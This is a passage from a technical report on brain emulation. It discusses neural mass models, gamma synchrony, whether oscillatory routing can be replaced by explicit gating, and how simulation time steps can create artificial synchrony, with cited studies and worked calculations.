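Each w is the strength of a connection, so w_EI is the effect of the inhibitory cells on the excitatory ones. The term h is input from elsewhere. The function f converts the total input into activity, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. The factor (1 − rE) leaves out neurons that fired too recently to fire again. The time constant τ, around 10 ms, determines how quickly activity responds to a change in input.

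A rhythm arises because inhibition lags behind excitation. When outside input raises E, the excitatory cells excite one another and push E higher. They also excite the inhibitory cells, so after a lag I rises and pushes E down. The inhibitory cells then lose their input, I falls after another lag, and E can rise again. With connection strengths of 16 (w_EE), 12 (w_EI), 15 (w_IE) and 3 (w_II) and a steady input of 1.25, this cycle repeats indefinitely. With strengths of 12, 4, 13 and 11 and no input, activity settles at a constant level.

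Castaldo, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2025), in *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models*, show that the rhythm needs connections in both directions between the two populations, and that a single population that excites itself cannot produce it. *Top-Down Influences on Local Networks* reports that a revised version of the model is more likely to keep oscillating if inhibition responds more slowly than excitation. The frequency depends on both τ and the connections. Doubling τ alone halves the frequency, so a programmer can tune the model to 40 Hz without representing individual spikes.

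In the Wilson-Cowan equations, E and I are the activity of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, averaged over time as well as over neurons. Cowan and colleagues note that the time averaging removes rhythms above 100 Hz but preserves the gamma band. However, the equations contain only average activity and no correlations, so they would be the same whether the neurons fired in synchronized groups or independently at the same average level.

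### Sparse synchrony

A population of neurons can oscillate without the rhythm showing in the average firing rate of a single neuron. In *Fast global oscillations in networks of integrate-and-fire neurons with low firing rates*, Brunel and Hakim (1999) simulated 5,000 identical inhibitory neurons. Each received connections from 1,000 of the others and noisy excitation from outside the network. The neurons fired irregularly, about 5 times a second. When the noise was weak, the population oscillated with a period of about 7 ms, or roughly 140 cycles a second. Only about 175 of the 5,000 neurons fired in each cycle, so a typical neuron fired in one cycle out of 29.

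This rhythm arises in a similar way to the Wilson–Cowan rhythm, but it needs only inhibitory cells. If more neurons than usual fire, the whole network receives more inhibition about 2 ms later. Firing drops, the inhibition weakens, and firing recovers. The period therefore depends mainly on how quickly the synapses act, not on how often each neuron fires. With synaptic currents that decayed over 10 ms, the frequency fell to about 40 Hz. At that frequency, a neuron that fires 5 times a second fires in only one of every eight cycles.

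Noise can also prevent the population rhythm. Brunel and Hakim found that the rhythm appears only if inhibitory feedback is strong enough compared with the random fluctuations in each neuron's input. A neuron's average firing rate is a poor indicator of whether the rhythm is present, because neurons can fire a few times a second with or without it. In these simulations, even the intervals between one neuron's spikes gave little sign of the rhythm.

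Comparing each spike with the activity of the population makes the rhythm easier to find. *Inferring collective synchrony observing spiking of one or several neurons* (2025) uses Brunel and Hakim's model with stronger coupling and follows one randomly chosen neuron. The neuron fired six times in the interval shown, each time at about the same phase of the population rhythm.

Kilpatrick and Ermentrout (2011), in *Sparse Gamma Rhythms Arising through Clustering in Adapting Neuronal Networks*, cite evidence that fast-spiking inhibitory neurons carry the gamma rhythm while excitatory pyramidal cells fire sparsely. An emulation could therefore match the average firing rate of every pyramidal cell and still have no gamma rhythm.

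### Averaged equations that include synchrony

The Wilson–Cowan equations can miss a rhythm that a spiking network produces. Devalle, Roxin and Montbrió (2017), in *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism*, simulated 1,000 inhibitory neurons that oscillated in the gamma band when their synaptic currents decayed over 5 ms. The corresponding Wilson–Cowan equations for one inhibitory population always settled into a steady state. Other researchers had added a fixed delay to the equations, which produces a rhythm with a period of about twice the delay, but the spiking network oscillated without one. The equations lacked the neurons' voltage, which determines how close they are to firing.

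Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015), in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, had already found equations that include it. They started with quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, a simple kind of spiking neuron whose voltage accelerates towards a spike and then resets. For a large population of these neurons, they derived two equations:

dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η + Jr + h(t) − π²r²

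Here r is the population's firing rate and v is its mean voltage. Each neuron has its own constant input, and these inputs are centred on η with a spread set by Δ. J is the strength of the connections, h(t) is an input that all the neurons share, and time is in units of the membrane time constant.

The two variables act on each other. When v is positive, many neurons are on their way to a spike, and the term 2rv makes the firing rate grow quickly. Each spike resets a neuron to a low voltage, and the term −π²r² represents this effect. The burst of firing therefore lowers v, and the rate falls again. Montbrió and colleagues compared the equations with a simulation of 10,000 spiking neurons. After a sudden increase in input, both showed the same damped oscillation, which occurred because a large fraction of the neurons briefly fired together.

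With instantaneous synapses and constant input, such oscillations always die out. Devalle and colleagues added a third equation for inhibitory synapses that take time to act. With a decay time of 5 ms, the three equations produced a lasting gamma rhythm that matched a simulation of 50,000 spiking neurons.

The rate and the voltage together also determine a standard measure of synchrony, the Kuramoto order parameter. Like the phase-locking value, it averages arrows of length 1, but here the direction of each arrow shows how far one neuron has got from one spike to the next. The average arrow, Z, has a length of 1 if all the neurons are at the same point in their cycles and 0 if they are evenly spread. Its direction is the population's average phase. Montbrió and colleagues showed that

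Z = (1 − W*) / (1 + W*), where W = πr + iv

The letter i is the square root of −1, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the part that contains it. The length of Z therefore follows from

|Z|² = [(1 − πr)² + v²] / [(1 + πr)² + v²]

Suppose two populations have a membrane time constant of 10 ms and are both firing, at this instant, at 32 spikes a second per neuron, which makes πr equal to 1. If v is 0 in the first population and 2 in the second, |Z| is 0 in the first and 0.71 in the second. The neurons in the second population have bunched together and are about to fire a volley, but a model that contained only r could not distinguish the two populations because their rates are the same.

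However, |Z| alone is not a reliable measure of synchronous spiking. As firing stops, |Z| approaches 1 whatever the value of v, because all the neurons gather near the same resting voltage. The silent phase of a slow wave in deep sleep would therefore score as almost perfect synchrony, without any synchronous spikes.

Other averaged models recover synchrony in different ways, so a model without spikes does not necessarily lack it. In *A Complex-Valued Firing-Rate Model That Approximates the Dynamics of Spiking Networks*, Schaffer, Ostojic and Abbott (2013) make the firing rate a complex number, and their model reproduces the changes in rate that occur when spikes partly synchronise.

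### What the averaged equations assume

Montbrió and colleagues' equations are exact only for an infinite number of neurons, each connected to every other. The differences between the neurons' inputs must also be fixed and follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually long tails. Pietras (2022) adds in *Exact finite-dimensional description for networks of globally coupled spiking neurons* that an exact description needs six variables instead of two if the population can start in any state.

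The collective behaviour seems to persist when some of these conditions are not met. Montbrió and colleagues got similar results when they simulated other distributions of input, and when they replaced fixed differences with random noise. *Coexistence of fast and slow gamma oscillations in one population* (2019) adapts the equations to a network of 10,000 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and reports that they reproduce its oscillations quite well. *Phase transformation and synchrony for a network of coupled Izhikevich neurons* (2024) derives similar equations for a neuron model with a wider range of firing patterns.

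Devalle and colleagues calculated that the lasting gamma rhythm disappears once the differences between neurons (Δ) exceed about 15% of the average input, or about 6% in a more realistic neuron model. A designer who gave every neuron in a population the same properties could therefore create a gamma rhythm that the original tissue didn't have.

The exact equations also first described a kind of synchrony unlike that in much of the brain. In Devalle and colleagues' rhythm, most neurons would fire regularly in isolation, and the synchronised ones fire once per cycle. Clusella and Montbrió (2022), in *Exact low-dimensional description for fast neural oscillations with low firing rates*, consider this a serious challenge to such models, because real neurons often fire irregularly and much less often than the population oscillates. They extend the exact approach to that case.

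### What the averages leave out

A population average doesn't record which neurons are firing together. If 10 neurons out of 100 fire in a volley, there are about 17 trillion possible groups of 10, and r and v are the same for all of them. Dividing the neurons into smaller populations, each with its own equations, recovers some of this information, because the model then keeps the phase differences between populations. But the division is fixed in advance, and the binding hypothesis needs neurons that can switch groups from one moment to the next.

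Averaging can also create coincidences that occur in no individual neuron. Suppose each neuron in a population fires only when two inputs arrive together, but half the neurons receive only the first input and half receive only the second. No neuron will fire, but a mean-field model may predict a strong response because the population as a whole receives both inputs at once. To avoid this, the designer must group neurons by their inputs as well as by type and location.

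Real populations of neurons are finite, which can make their rhythms less regular. In Brunel and Hakim's simulations, the phase of the rhythm drifted at random. The rhythm stayed regular for longer in larger populations, in proportion to the number of neurons, provided that each neuron kept the same number of connections. An infinite population's rhythm would be perfectly regular, unlike the short, irregular bouts of synchrony that Singer describes. Brunel and Hakim also derived a population equation with a noise term that reproduces the drift, so a population model can recover some of this irregularity.

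Small groups of neurons may not oscillate. Börgers, Talei Franzesi and colleagues (2012), in *Minimal Size of Cell Assemblies Coordinated by Gamma Oscillations*, found that gamma breaks down when too few cells receive a strong input. An equation for an infinite population has no such minimum, so it could give a tiny group of active neurons a rhythm they could not sustain in the brain.

Rate and mean-field models also leave out spike timing that affects learning. Many synapses strengthen if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaken if it fires shortly after. Suppose neurons A and B each fire 5 times a second. The connection from A to B strengthens if A always fires 5 ms before B, and weakens if A always fires 5 ms after B. A rate model can't distinguish these cases because the firing rates are the same, and a mean-field model doesn't represent individual neurons.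 An emulation built on either model might behave correctly at first and then form different memories than the original brain would have. Its designers could substitute a learning rule based on rates, but they would have to show that it produced the same changes in the synapses.

### Slow and fast rate units

Whether a rate unit can carry a rhythm depends on its averaging window. If a signal rises and falls f times a second, averaging it over a sliding window of T seconds multiplies the size of the rhythm by

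|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

| Averaging window | Rhythm left at 2 Hz | At 8 Hz | At 40 Hz | At 70 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 10 ms | more than 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 100 ms | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

A unit that averages activity over a 100 ms window cannot represent gamma synchrony, because the window contains exactly four cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm and the peaks and troughs cancel. It also loses most of an 8 Hz rhythm. A 5 ms window preserves nearly all of the 40 Hz rhythm but delays the signal by about 2.5 ms, a tenth of a cycle. A programmer could subtract this from the delay on the outgoing fibres.

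Fast rate units still lose some synchrony between individual neurons. Suppose two neurons each fire on one cycle in eight of a 40 Hz rhythm, always at the same phase. They will fire together about 0.6 times a second if each fires on cycles independently of the other, and 5 times a second if they always fire on the same cycles. A rate unit that represents each neuron's average tendency to fire would rise and fall in the same way in both cases, so it would preserve the phase locking to the rhythm but not the eightfold difference in coincidences.

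### Which theories would accept a population rhythm

Llinás's theory is the easiest to satisfy with averaged equations, because it depends on when signals from the specific and nonspecific loops reach the layer 5 cells. A mean-field model could include separate populations for the thalamic nuclei and the cortical layers, with the correct delays between them. Each loop would need more than one population, because different contents of experience need different ones. The neurons in each layer 5 population would also have to receive both inputs, or the model would produce false coincidences. Slow rate units would fail because they have no 40 Hz rhythm to align.

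Gamma binding is more demanding, because an overall rhythm doesn't show which features belong together. If small groups of neurons with the same preferences always acted as units, each group could have its own mean-field equations, and the phase differences between groups could bind the features. That might be enough for Crick and Koch's 1990 theory. In Singer's version, neighbouring neurons can belong to different groups, so an emulation would need spikes, or something that recorded each neuron's firing nearly as precisely. If the brain binds features by raising firing rates, as Roelfsema argues, fast rate units would be adequate. Activity takes 100 to 300 ms to spread through an object, which would span only one to three averaging windows in slow rate units.

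The dynamic core hypothesis does not require a population rhythm, and a single rhythm shared by the whole cortex might count against the presence of a core. As concluded earlier, fast rate units could probably form a core, but slow ones probably could not. Mean-field populations could also form one, and if Tononi is right about minicolumns, one population per minicolumn might be enough. Larger populations would be riskier, because the model omits any differences among the neurons inside them.

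An engineer who is unsure which theory is true should therefore use spiking neurons, at least in the thalamus and cortex. Mean-field equations are reasonable where there is evidence that neurons in a population share their inputs and that their individual spikes have no separate effects.

### What current emulations use

Most prominent brain models already simulate spikes. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the State of Brain Emulation Report, grades models by detail. The guide pairs non-spiking neurons with timing precision of hundreds of milliseconds, spiking point neurons with tens of milliseconds, and multi-compartment neurons with a millisecond or less. These pairings describe typical projects, not the limits of each class, since a point neuron's spike times can also be accurate to a fraction of a millisecond. Schons's standard for a "biologically faithful"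 emulation requires both multi-compartment neurons and millisecond timing, and no existing model meets the whole standard.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fruit fly brain, with more than 127,000 neurons. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire units, a simple kind of spiking point neuron, connected according to a wiring diagram of a real fly's brain. The researchers checked it against known circuits for feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that the right neurons affect one another, but it did not test whether their spikes synchronise as they do in a fly.

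Models of mammalian cortex are often more detailed and less complete. In late 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle reported a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped all the connections of a mouse's cortex, so modelers must fill in much of the wiring from statistics. Schons describes a basic human-scale model that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations approaching this size rely on simplified biophysics.

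These projects suggest that the main obstacle to accurate timing is now a lack of data rather than the class of model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Schons's guide specifies recordings of more than 40 frames a second, but at 40 frames a second each frame lasts 25 ms, a whole cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm. A spiking emulation could therefore match every frame of such a recording even if every neuron fired at the wrong phase of that rhythm.

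## Deciding whether oscillatory routing can be replaced by explicit gating

An emulation built from slow rate units has no gamma rhythm, so its designers must find another way to do whatever the rhythm does in the brain. The rhythm may control routing, which means determining which of a neuron's inputs affect it at a given moment. For example, when someone follows one voice in a crowded room, the brain transmits that voice much better than the others, even though its wiring stays the same.

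Pascal Fries proposed the communication-through-coherence hypothesis in 2005. A group of neurons with a gamma rhythm is easy to excite for part of each cycle and hard to excite for the rest, because inhibition follows each burst of excitation. A sender whose spikes arrive during the excitable part can therefore drive the group, while an equally active sender whose spikes arrive during the inhibition has little effect. The brain could change which sender drives the group by shifting the phase of a sender's rhythm relative to the group's, without changing any connections.

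Fries revised the hypothesis in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015). He proposed that attention makes the neurons representing the selected stimulus synchronise more strongly and at a higher gamma frequency. These neurons entrain the receiving neurons, pulling them into step, and the receivers' inhibition then shuts out competing inputs. Slower signals at 8 to 20 Hz, mostly from higher areas, control the gamma rhythm, and attention samples stimuli rhythmically, seven or eight times a second.

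*Phase Difference between Model Cortical Areas Determines Level of Information Transfer* distinguishes theories in which oscillations tag neurons as belonging together from theories in which they filter a circuit's inputs. Gamma binding is a tagging theory, and communication through coherence is a filtering theory. Explicit gating that replaced the filtering would not necessarily replace the tagging.

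### A simple gain rule

A cosine gives a rough description of the filter:

g = g₀(1 + m cos Δφ)

Here g is the gain, or effective strength, of a connection, and g₀ is its average strength. Δφ is the difference between the phase at which the spikes arrive and the phase at which the receiver is most excitable. The number m, from 0 to 1, determines how strongly Δφ affects the gain.

Suppose g₀ is 1, m is 0.8 and two senders fire at the same rate. Spikes from sender A arrive when the receiver is most excitable, so the cosine is 1 and the gain is 1.8. Spikes from sender B arrive half a cycle later, so the cosine is −1 and the gain is 0.2. A therefore has nine times as much effect as B. If the receiver's rhythm shifts by half a cycle, the two gains swap.

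The selection is this sharp only if both senders keep to their phases. If B fires at random points in the cycle, its average gain is 1, and A's advantage is less than two to one. *Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* (Spyropoulos, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) cites a modelling study in which Akam and colleagues object to the hypothesis because input from other senders will often arrive at an excitable moment by chance, even if the selected sender is perfectly phase-locked to the receiver.

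Jitter also weakens the selection, because it reduces m by the same factor as it reduces phase locking.

| Timing at 40 Hz, with m = 0.8 | Gain of selected sender | Gain of ignored sender | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both senders exactly on phase | 1.80 | 0.20 | 9 to 1 |
| Both with 1 ms of jitter | 1.78 | 0.22 | 8 to 1 |
| Both with 5 ms of jitter | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2 to 1 |
| Both 5 ms late every time | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.7 to 1 |
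| Ignored sender fires at random phases | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.8 to 1 |

### Evidence that phase affects what gets through

Bosman, Schoffelen and colleagues (2012), in *Attentional stimulus selection through selective synchronization between monkey visual areas*, used two stimuli that activated separate sites in V1 but activated the same site in V4 equally strongly. The V4 site synchronised selectively with the V1 site for the task-relevant stimulus. According to the University of Freiburg (2012), the relevant V1 site had a gamma frequency 2 to 3 Hz higher than the irrelevant one and 4 to 6 Hz higher than V4, and the gamma influence ran mainly from V1 to V4. Fries's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a recording can't show that the synchrony caused the selection.

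*Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal* (Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter, 2025) reports an intervention in two macaques, which watched a shape that kept changing and released a lever when its original form reappeared. At random moments, a single weak electrical pulse in area V2 produced a volley of spikes that reached V4 about 10 ms later. In the sessions where the pulses increased errors, the monkeys missed the target in 31.9% of trials when the volley arrived during the most disruptive quarter of V4's gamma cycle, compared with 15% during the least disruptive quarter and 12.5% without a pulse. Volleys arriving in the most disruptive quarter also slowed correct responses by 45 to 70 ms. V4 neurons fired extra spikes only when the volley arrived within a window about a quarter of a cycle wide.

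The volley therefore added 19.4 percentage points of misses at the best phase and 2.5 at the worst, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The gain rule gives a similar ratio when m is 0.8, though misses may not rise in proportion to gain. The narrow window suggests that a real gate would be sharper than a cosine.

This is strong evidence that V4 responds differently to the same spikes at different gamma phases. But the electrode produced an artificial volley, probably more synchronous than most natural input. The experiment does not show that attention works by timing natural spikes to arrive at the right phase.

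### Evidence that coherence is a by-product

Coherence between two areas can arise without any filtering. An electrode in V4 picks up synaptic currents, including those produced by spikes from V1. If V1 has a gamma rhythm, some of V4's currents will follow it after a short delay, and recordings from the two areas will be coherent even if V4's neurons never fire in step with V1.

*A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication based on connectivity* (Schneider and Broggini, 2021) reports evidence for this explanation. Changes in rhythm power accounted for large changes in coherence between frontal and parietal cortex, and between the thalamus and V1. Simulations and experiments that controlled neurons with light indicated that coherence came mainly from synaptic input, not from entrained spiking.

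Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, give a formula for the simplest case:

C² = w²α / (1 + w²α)

C² is the squared coherence at one frequency, w is the strength of the connection, and α is the sender's own power at that frequency divided by the receiver's. If w is 0.5 and the sender and receiver have equal power, C² is 0.2. If the sender has four times the receiver's power, C² rises to 0.5, even though the connection hasn't changed. The receiver's phase has no effect on what gets through.

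The formula can also explain Bosman and colleagues' result, in which attention raised V1's gamma frequency but not its power. As V1's frequency moves away from V4's preferred frequency, V4 has less power of its own at V1's frequency, so α and coherence both rise. In Dowdall and colleagues' simulations, coherence rose if the receiver added up its inputs over time, but fell if the receiver resonated, meaning that it responded best to inputs at its own preferred frequency.

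Vinck, Uran and colleagues argue in *Principles of large-scale neural interactions* (2023) that resonance and non-linear integration, in which a neuron's response is not just the sum of its inputs, are viable alternatives to communication through coherence. The simulations count against simple resonance as the explanation for the V1 and V4 recordings, but not against non-linear integration.

Recordings from single neurons are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Spyropoulos and colleagues recorded from V1 and V4 in two macaques during an attention task. V1's gamma rhythm engaged fast-spiking inhibitory neurons in V4's input layer, but not V4's excitatory neurons. Attention still raised the firing rates of both types, most strongly in the upper layers. These increases began before the changes in V1's firing, and well before the increase in gamma phase locking. The firing rate of a single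 V4 neuron was also a better predictor of where the monkey was attending than phase locking between the two areas.

This result is compatible with the findings of Drebitz and colleagues. V4 may be more excitable at some gamma phases even if attention rarely uses this. Drebitz and colleagues also stimulated V2, whereas Spyropoulos and colleagues studied input from V1.

Recent work has not settled whether coherence causes communication between brain areas or results from it. *Top-down and bottom-up interactions rely on nested brain oscillations*, a 2025 study that used magnetic stimulation in people, acknowledges that coherence may result from communication, but notes that phase shifts could still select inputs over short periods. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* presents a model in which the same circuit produces both coherence and communication,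 so two areas communicate most effectively at the frequencies where they are most coherent. Coherence could then be a good sign of communication without causing it.

*Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026) argues that gamma can't be an independently controlled channel, because its frequency and strength depend on local excitation, inhibition and synapses. This objection seems too strong. If attention increases local excitation, gamma's frequency could rise, which is what Fries's revised hypothesis needs.

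Phase probably affects how well some signals get through, but it is doubtful that attention depends mainly on gamma coherence. An engineer should therefore not set the gates from coherence alone. Dowdall and colleagues propose multiplying the squared coherence by the receiver's power to estimate how much signal gets through. If coherence rises only because the receiver's own rhythm has weakened, this estimate stays the same.

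### Building the gate

The simplest gate works without any rhythm: the emulation multiplies the strength of every connection from the attended group by 1.8 and every connection from the ignored group by 0.2, and swaps the numbers when attention moves. A more detailed gate stores a phase for each group, advances it at every time step, and calculates the multipliers from the phase difference.

*From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (Dan and Wu, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that uses something like the detailed gate. Each spiking unit is paired with an oscillator that has its own phase and natural frequency, and the oscillators influence one another through adjustable phase lags. The program takes the sine of the oscillator's phase a short time earlier and scales it to between 0 and 1. The result multiplies the unit's input and controls how far its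 voltage can change, so a value of 0 freezes the voltage. The system performs well at decoding human brain scans and at several other tasks. This shows that such gates can work in a computer, but not that they can reproduce the routing in a particular brain.

For that, the gate would have to track the phases to within a few milliseconds. As the table shows, a constant error of 5 ms at 40 Hz removes most of the selected sender's advantage.

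The gate would also have to follow changes in frequency. Ahmed and Cash report that gamma frequency shifts with visual contrast and running speed, and that parts of V1 can have different frequencies when a large image contains several contrasts. If a sender runs at 42 Hz and its receiver at 40 Hz, the gain will swing from 1.8 to 0.2 and back twice a second. With the difference of 4 to 6 Hz between V1 and V4, it would swing four to six times a second. The gate therefore has to include entrainment, which can hold the phases together for a while despite the difference. Entrainment may be easier between V1 and V2, since Ahmed and Cash cite evidence that their frequencies change together.

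Delays need to be handled separately in each direction. If two areas have 40 Hz rhythms that peak together, and spikes take 5 ms to travel either way, both signals arrive 5 ms after the receiving area's peak and have a gain of 1.25. If the second area instead lags the first by 5 ms, the forward signal arrives at the peak and has a gain of 1.8, but the return signal arrives 10 ms after the peak and has a gain of only 0.35. According to *Communication through coherence with inter-areal delays* (2015), the original hypothesis proposed a lag for one-way communication and no lag for two-way communication. The gain also depends on frequency, so a signal arriving 5 ms after the peak has a gain of 0.75 at 60 Hz rather than 1.25.

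Even a gate with the correct phases and delays could be too weak, because the gain rule accounts for the receiver's excitability but not for the added effect of spikes arriving together. In the first example of a neuron with 100 inputs, the gate would need a gain of about 4, rather than 1.8, to make up for the lost synchrony. An engineer should therefore calibrate the gate against the receiver's output.

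Learning is the hardest effect to replace, because the order of spikes affects which synapses strengthen. A rhythm that makes a selected sender's spikes arrive at the right moment would therefore strengthen that sender's synapses as well as route its signals. If the routing gate does not reproduce this timing, the designers could add a second gate to control changes in synaptic strength, but they would have to check it against a spiking model over long periods.

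Drebitz and colleagues' experiment suggests a test of the whole design, in which an engineer injects volleys of spikes into the emulated V2 at random moments. In a monkey's brain, the effect of a volley depends strongly on when it arrives in the gamma cycle. With the simplest gate, which has no phases, the average effect would be the same throughout the cycle. That gate could therefore reproduce ordinary behaviour and still respond incorrectly to brief disturbances.

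### Whether consciousness survives the change

An accurate gate can replace synchrony without loss if synchrony matters to consciousness only because of what it routes. But if coherence is part of what consciousness is, the gate removes that part without changing behaviour, so no one could detect the loss from the emulation's own reports. The same problem arises if engineers replace neurons one at a time.

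Communication through coherence is a theory of how neurons communicate, and it does not commit anyone to either view of consciousness. Crick and Koch's 2003 account fits the first view, because in it synchrony only helps a coalition of neurons to win. Global workspace theory also fits the first view. Its supporters predicted gamma synchrony in the Cogitate test, but another way of broadcasting the same information should work as well.

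Singer and Melloni's theory is the clearest example of the second view because, in Closer To Truth's summary, it describes consciousness as large-scale synchrony. Singer's commitment to that view is less clear in *Cortical Dynamics*, which reviews evidence that synchrony and oscillations support specific computations but leaves open whether something else could perform them.

It is also unclear whether explicit gating could replace oscillations under Llinás's theory. A gate could multiply the specific and nonspecific inputs to each layer 5 cell and so detect when both are present. That would be enough if the conscious moment depends on the cell's response, but not if it depends on the 40 Hz rhythm itself.

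Edelman and Tononi's dynamic core needs strong and varied interactions, which gates could in principle provide. Supporters of integrated information theory also predicted gamma synchrony, but the theory identifies consciousness with causal structure, so neither synchrony nor preserved behaviour would be enough to show that an emulation with gates is conscious. Adding a gate shared by many connections changes the causal structure, which could change Φ even if every signal still reached the right place.

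The detailed gate may satisfy some people who hold the second view, because it keeps a phase for every group and uses those phases to determine how strongly the groups affect one another. Someone who thinks consciousness requires coherence between areas could argue that this is coherence, since an emulated spike is also only a number in a computer. The gate would not satisfy someone who thinks particular neurons must fire together, because one phase per group does not record which neurons fired.

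An engineer who can't rule out that consciousness depends on synchrony itself should keep the spikes and use oscillations to route signals. In a spiking emulation with accurate inhibition and delays, this should require little extra programming, and an explicit gate would save little computation. Explicit gating is most useful in an emulation without spikes, whose designers have already accepted the risk that consciousness depends on synchrony.

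## Choosing time steps and avoiding false synchrony

A spiking emulation has to calculate when each neuron fires. The method of calculation can add synchrony that the original brain did not have, even if every neuron and connection in the model is correct.

### Fixed steps and events

In *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues distinguish two families of methods. A fixed-step program updates every neuron at a fixed interval, such as 0.1 ms, and usually places each spike at the end of the step in which it occurred. An event-driven program updates a neuron only when it sends or receives a spike, and calculates the time of each spike directly.

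The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron shows the difference. Suppose its voltage v is 0 at rest and it fires when v reaches 1, after which v returns to 0. Each arriving spike raises v at once by an amount w, and between spikes v decays with a time constant τ. With a fixed step of length h, the update is

v(t + h) = v(t) e^(−h/τ) + the sum of w for all spikes that arrived during the step

and the neuron fires at t + h if the result is 1 or more. The event-driven program instead goes from one arriving spike, at time tₖ₋₁, to the next, at time tₖ:

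v(tₖ) = v(tₖ₋₁) e^(−(tₖ − tₖ₋₁)/τ) + wₖ

The neuron fires at tₖ if the result is 1 or more.

The two methods can differ on whether a neuron fires at all. Suppose τ is 20 ms, v starts at 0.83, and two spikes that each add 0.1 arrive after 0.1 and 0.2 ms. In the event-driven calculation, v reaches 1.02 at the second spike and the neuron fires. With a 1 ms step, the starting voltage decays for the full millisecond before the program adds the two spikes, so v reaches only 0.99 and the neuron does not fire.

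Event-driven methods are simple here because v can cross the threshold only when a spike arrives. If a steady current pulls v towards a level u above the threshold, the neuron can fire between arrivals, and the program needs a formula for the waiting time:

T = τ ln[(u − v) / (u − 1)]

With τ = 10 ms, u = 1.15 and v = 0, the neuron fires after 20.4 ms. If another spike arrives first, the program has to recalculate T, so it keeps a list of predicted spikes for all neurons and relies only on the earliest. There is no such formula for detailed neuron models with ion channels. For these, Lytton and Hines developed an approximate method that gives each neuron its own time step and shortens it as the voltage nears threshold.

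Event-driven programs save little work when neurons receive many spikes. A neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 ms on average, so it needs as many updates as it would with a fixed step of 0.1 ms. The event-driven program also has to keep its list of pending spikes in time order.

### How a grid creates synchrony

A fixed time step restricts spikes to a grid of allowed times. The rounding error seems to weaken phase locking only slightly. On a 1 ms grid, the errors are spread evenly over 1 ms, so their standard deviation is the step divided by the square root of 12, or 0.29 ms. By the earlier formula for jitter, a neuron with this much error keeps 99.7% of its phase locking to a 40 Hz rhythm and 99.2% to a 70 Hz rhythm.

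Unlike ordinary jitter, rounding moves the spikes of different neurons to the same moments. For example, the earlier leaky neuron needs 10 mV to fire. If it receives a volley of 25 spikes worth 0.5 mV each, spread evenly over 3 ms, its voltage peaks at 9.4 mV and it does not fire. But if the program uses a 1 ms step and the volley starts at a grid point, the spikes arrive in three batches of eight or nine, which push the voltage above 10 mV and make the neuron fire. Other neurons that receive the same volley will fire at the same grid point, so the next volley will be perfectly synchronous. With a 0.1 ms step, the voltage peaks at 9.5 mV and the neuron correctly does not fire.

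A grid can also lock the phases of steadily driven neurons. If two unconnected neurons would fire every 20.1 ms and every 20.9 ms, their spikes should drift past each other about twice a second. On a 1 ms grid, both reach threshold between the 20th and 21st steps, so both fire every 21 ms and their phase difference never changes. Irregular input would break up this pattern, but the spikes would still fall on the grid.

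Delays can have the same effect. In a cortical model that van Albada and colleagues simulated, signals from inhibitory neurons take 0.75 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.375 ms. Rounding these delays to whole milliseconds, with a minimum of 1 ms, would make about 98% of them identical.

### The step size that synchrony needs

Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) showed in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* that standard fixed-step methods need very small time steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks correctly. According to *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, from the widely used simulator NEST, their test network is small and completely connected, with excitatory integrate-and-fire neurons. NEST's version has 128 neurons.

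Hansel and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks* (Shelley and Tao, 2001) explains. If a neuron's voltage is below threshold at the start of a step and above it at the end, the program draws a straight line between the two values and sets the spike time to the point where the line crosses the threshold. The program then resets the voltage at that time, which gives the neuron the rest of the step to recover. If the program resets the voltage at the end of the step, the error shrinks only in proportion to the step size, however sophisticated the rest of the method is.

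Step length alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Shelley and Tao compared methods on a ring of 128 neurons. To calculate voltages to six digits, the basic method would have needed steps of a millionth of a millisecond, while the method with the remedy needed steps of 0.01 ms and a more elaborate version needed 0.5 ms. No emulation needs six digits, and the 0.5 ms result depends on synapses whose effect begins very smoothly.

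*Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* (Morrison, Straube and colleagues, 2007) combines fixed steps with precise spike times. Each spike carries the number of its step and an offset giving its exact position within the step. If the shortest transmission delay is at least one step, no neuron can affect another during the same step. The program can therefore take each neuron through the step separately and then deliver all the spikes, without a central list of predicted spikes.

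Halving the time step halves the error when spike times are restricted to the grid. If spike times between steps are instead estimated by fitting a straight line to the voltages, halving the step divides the error by four, and with a cubic curve it divides the error by 16. With the cubic curve and steps of about 0.001 ms, the error in a single neuron's spike times was around 10⁻¹⁴ ms, near the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. The program had to handle both incoming and outgoing spikes precisely, because doing so only for incoming spikes gave no real advantage.

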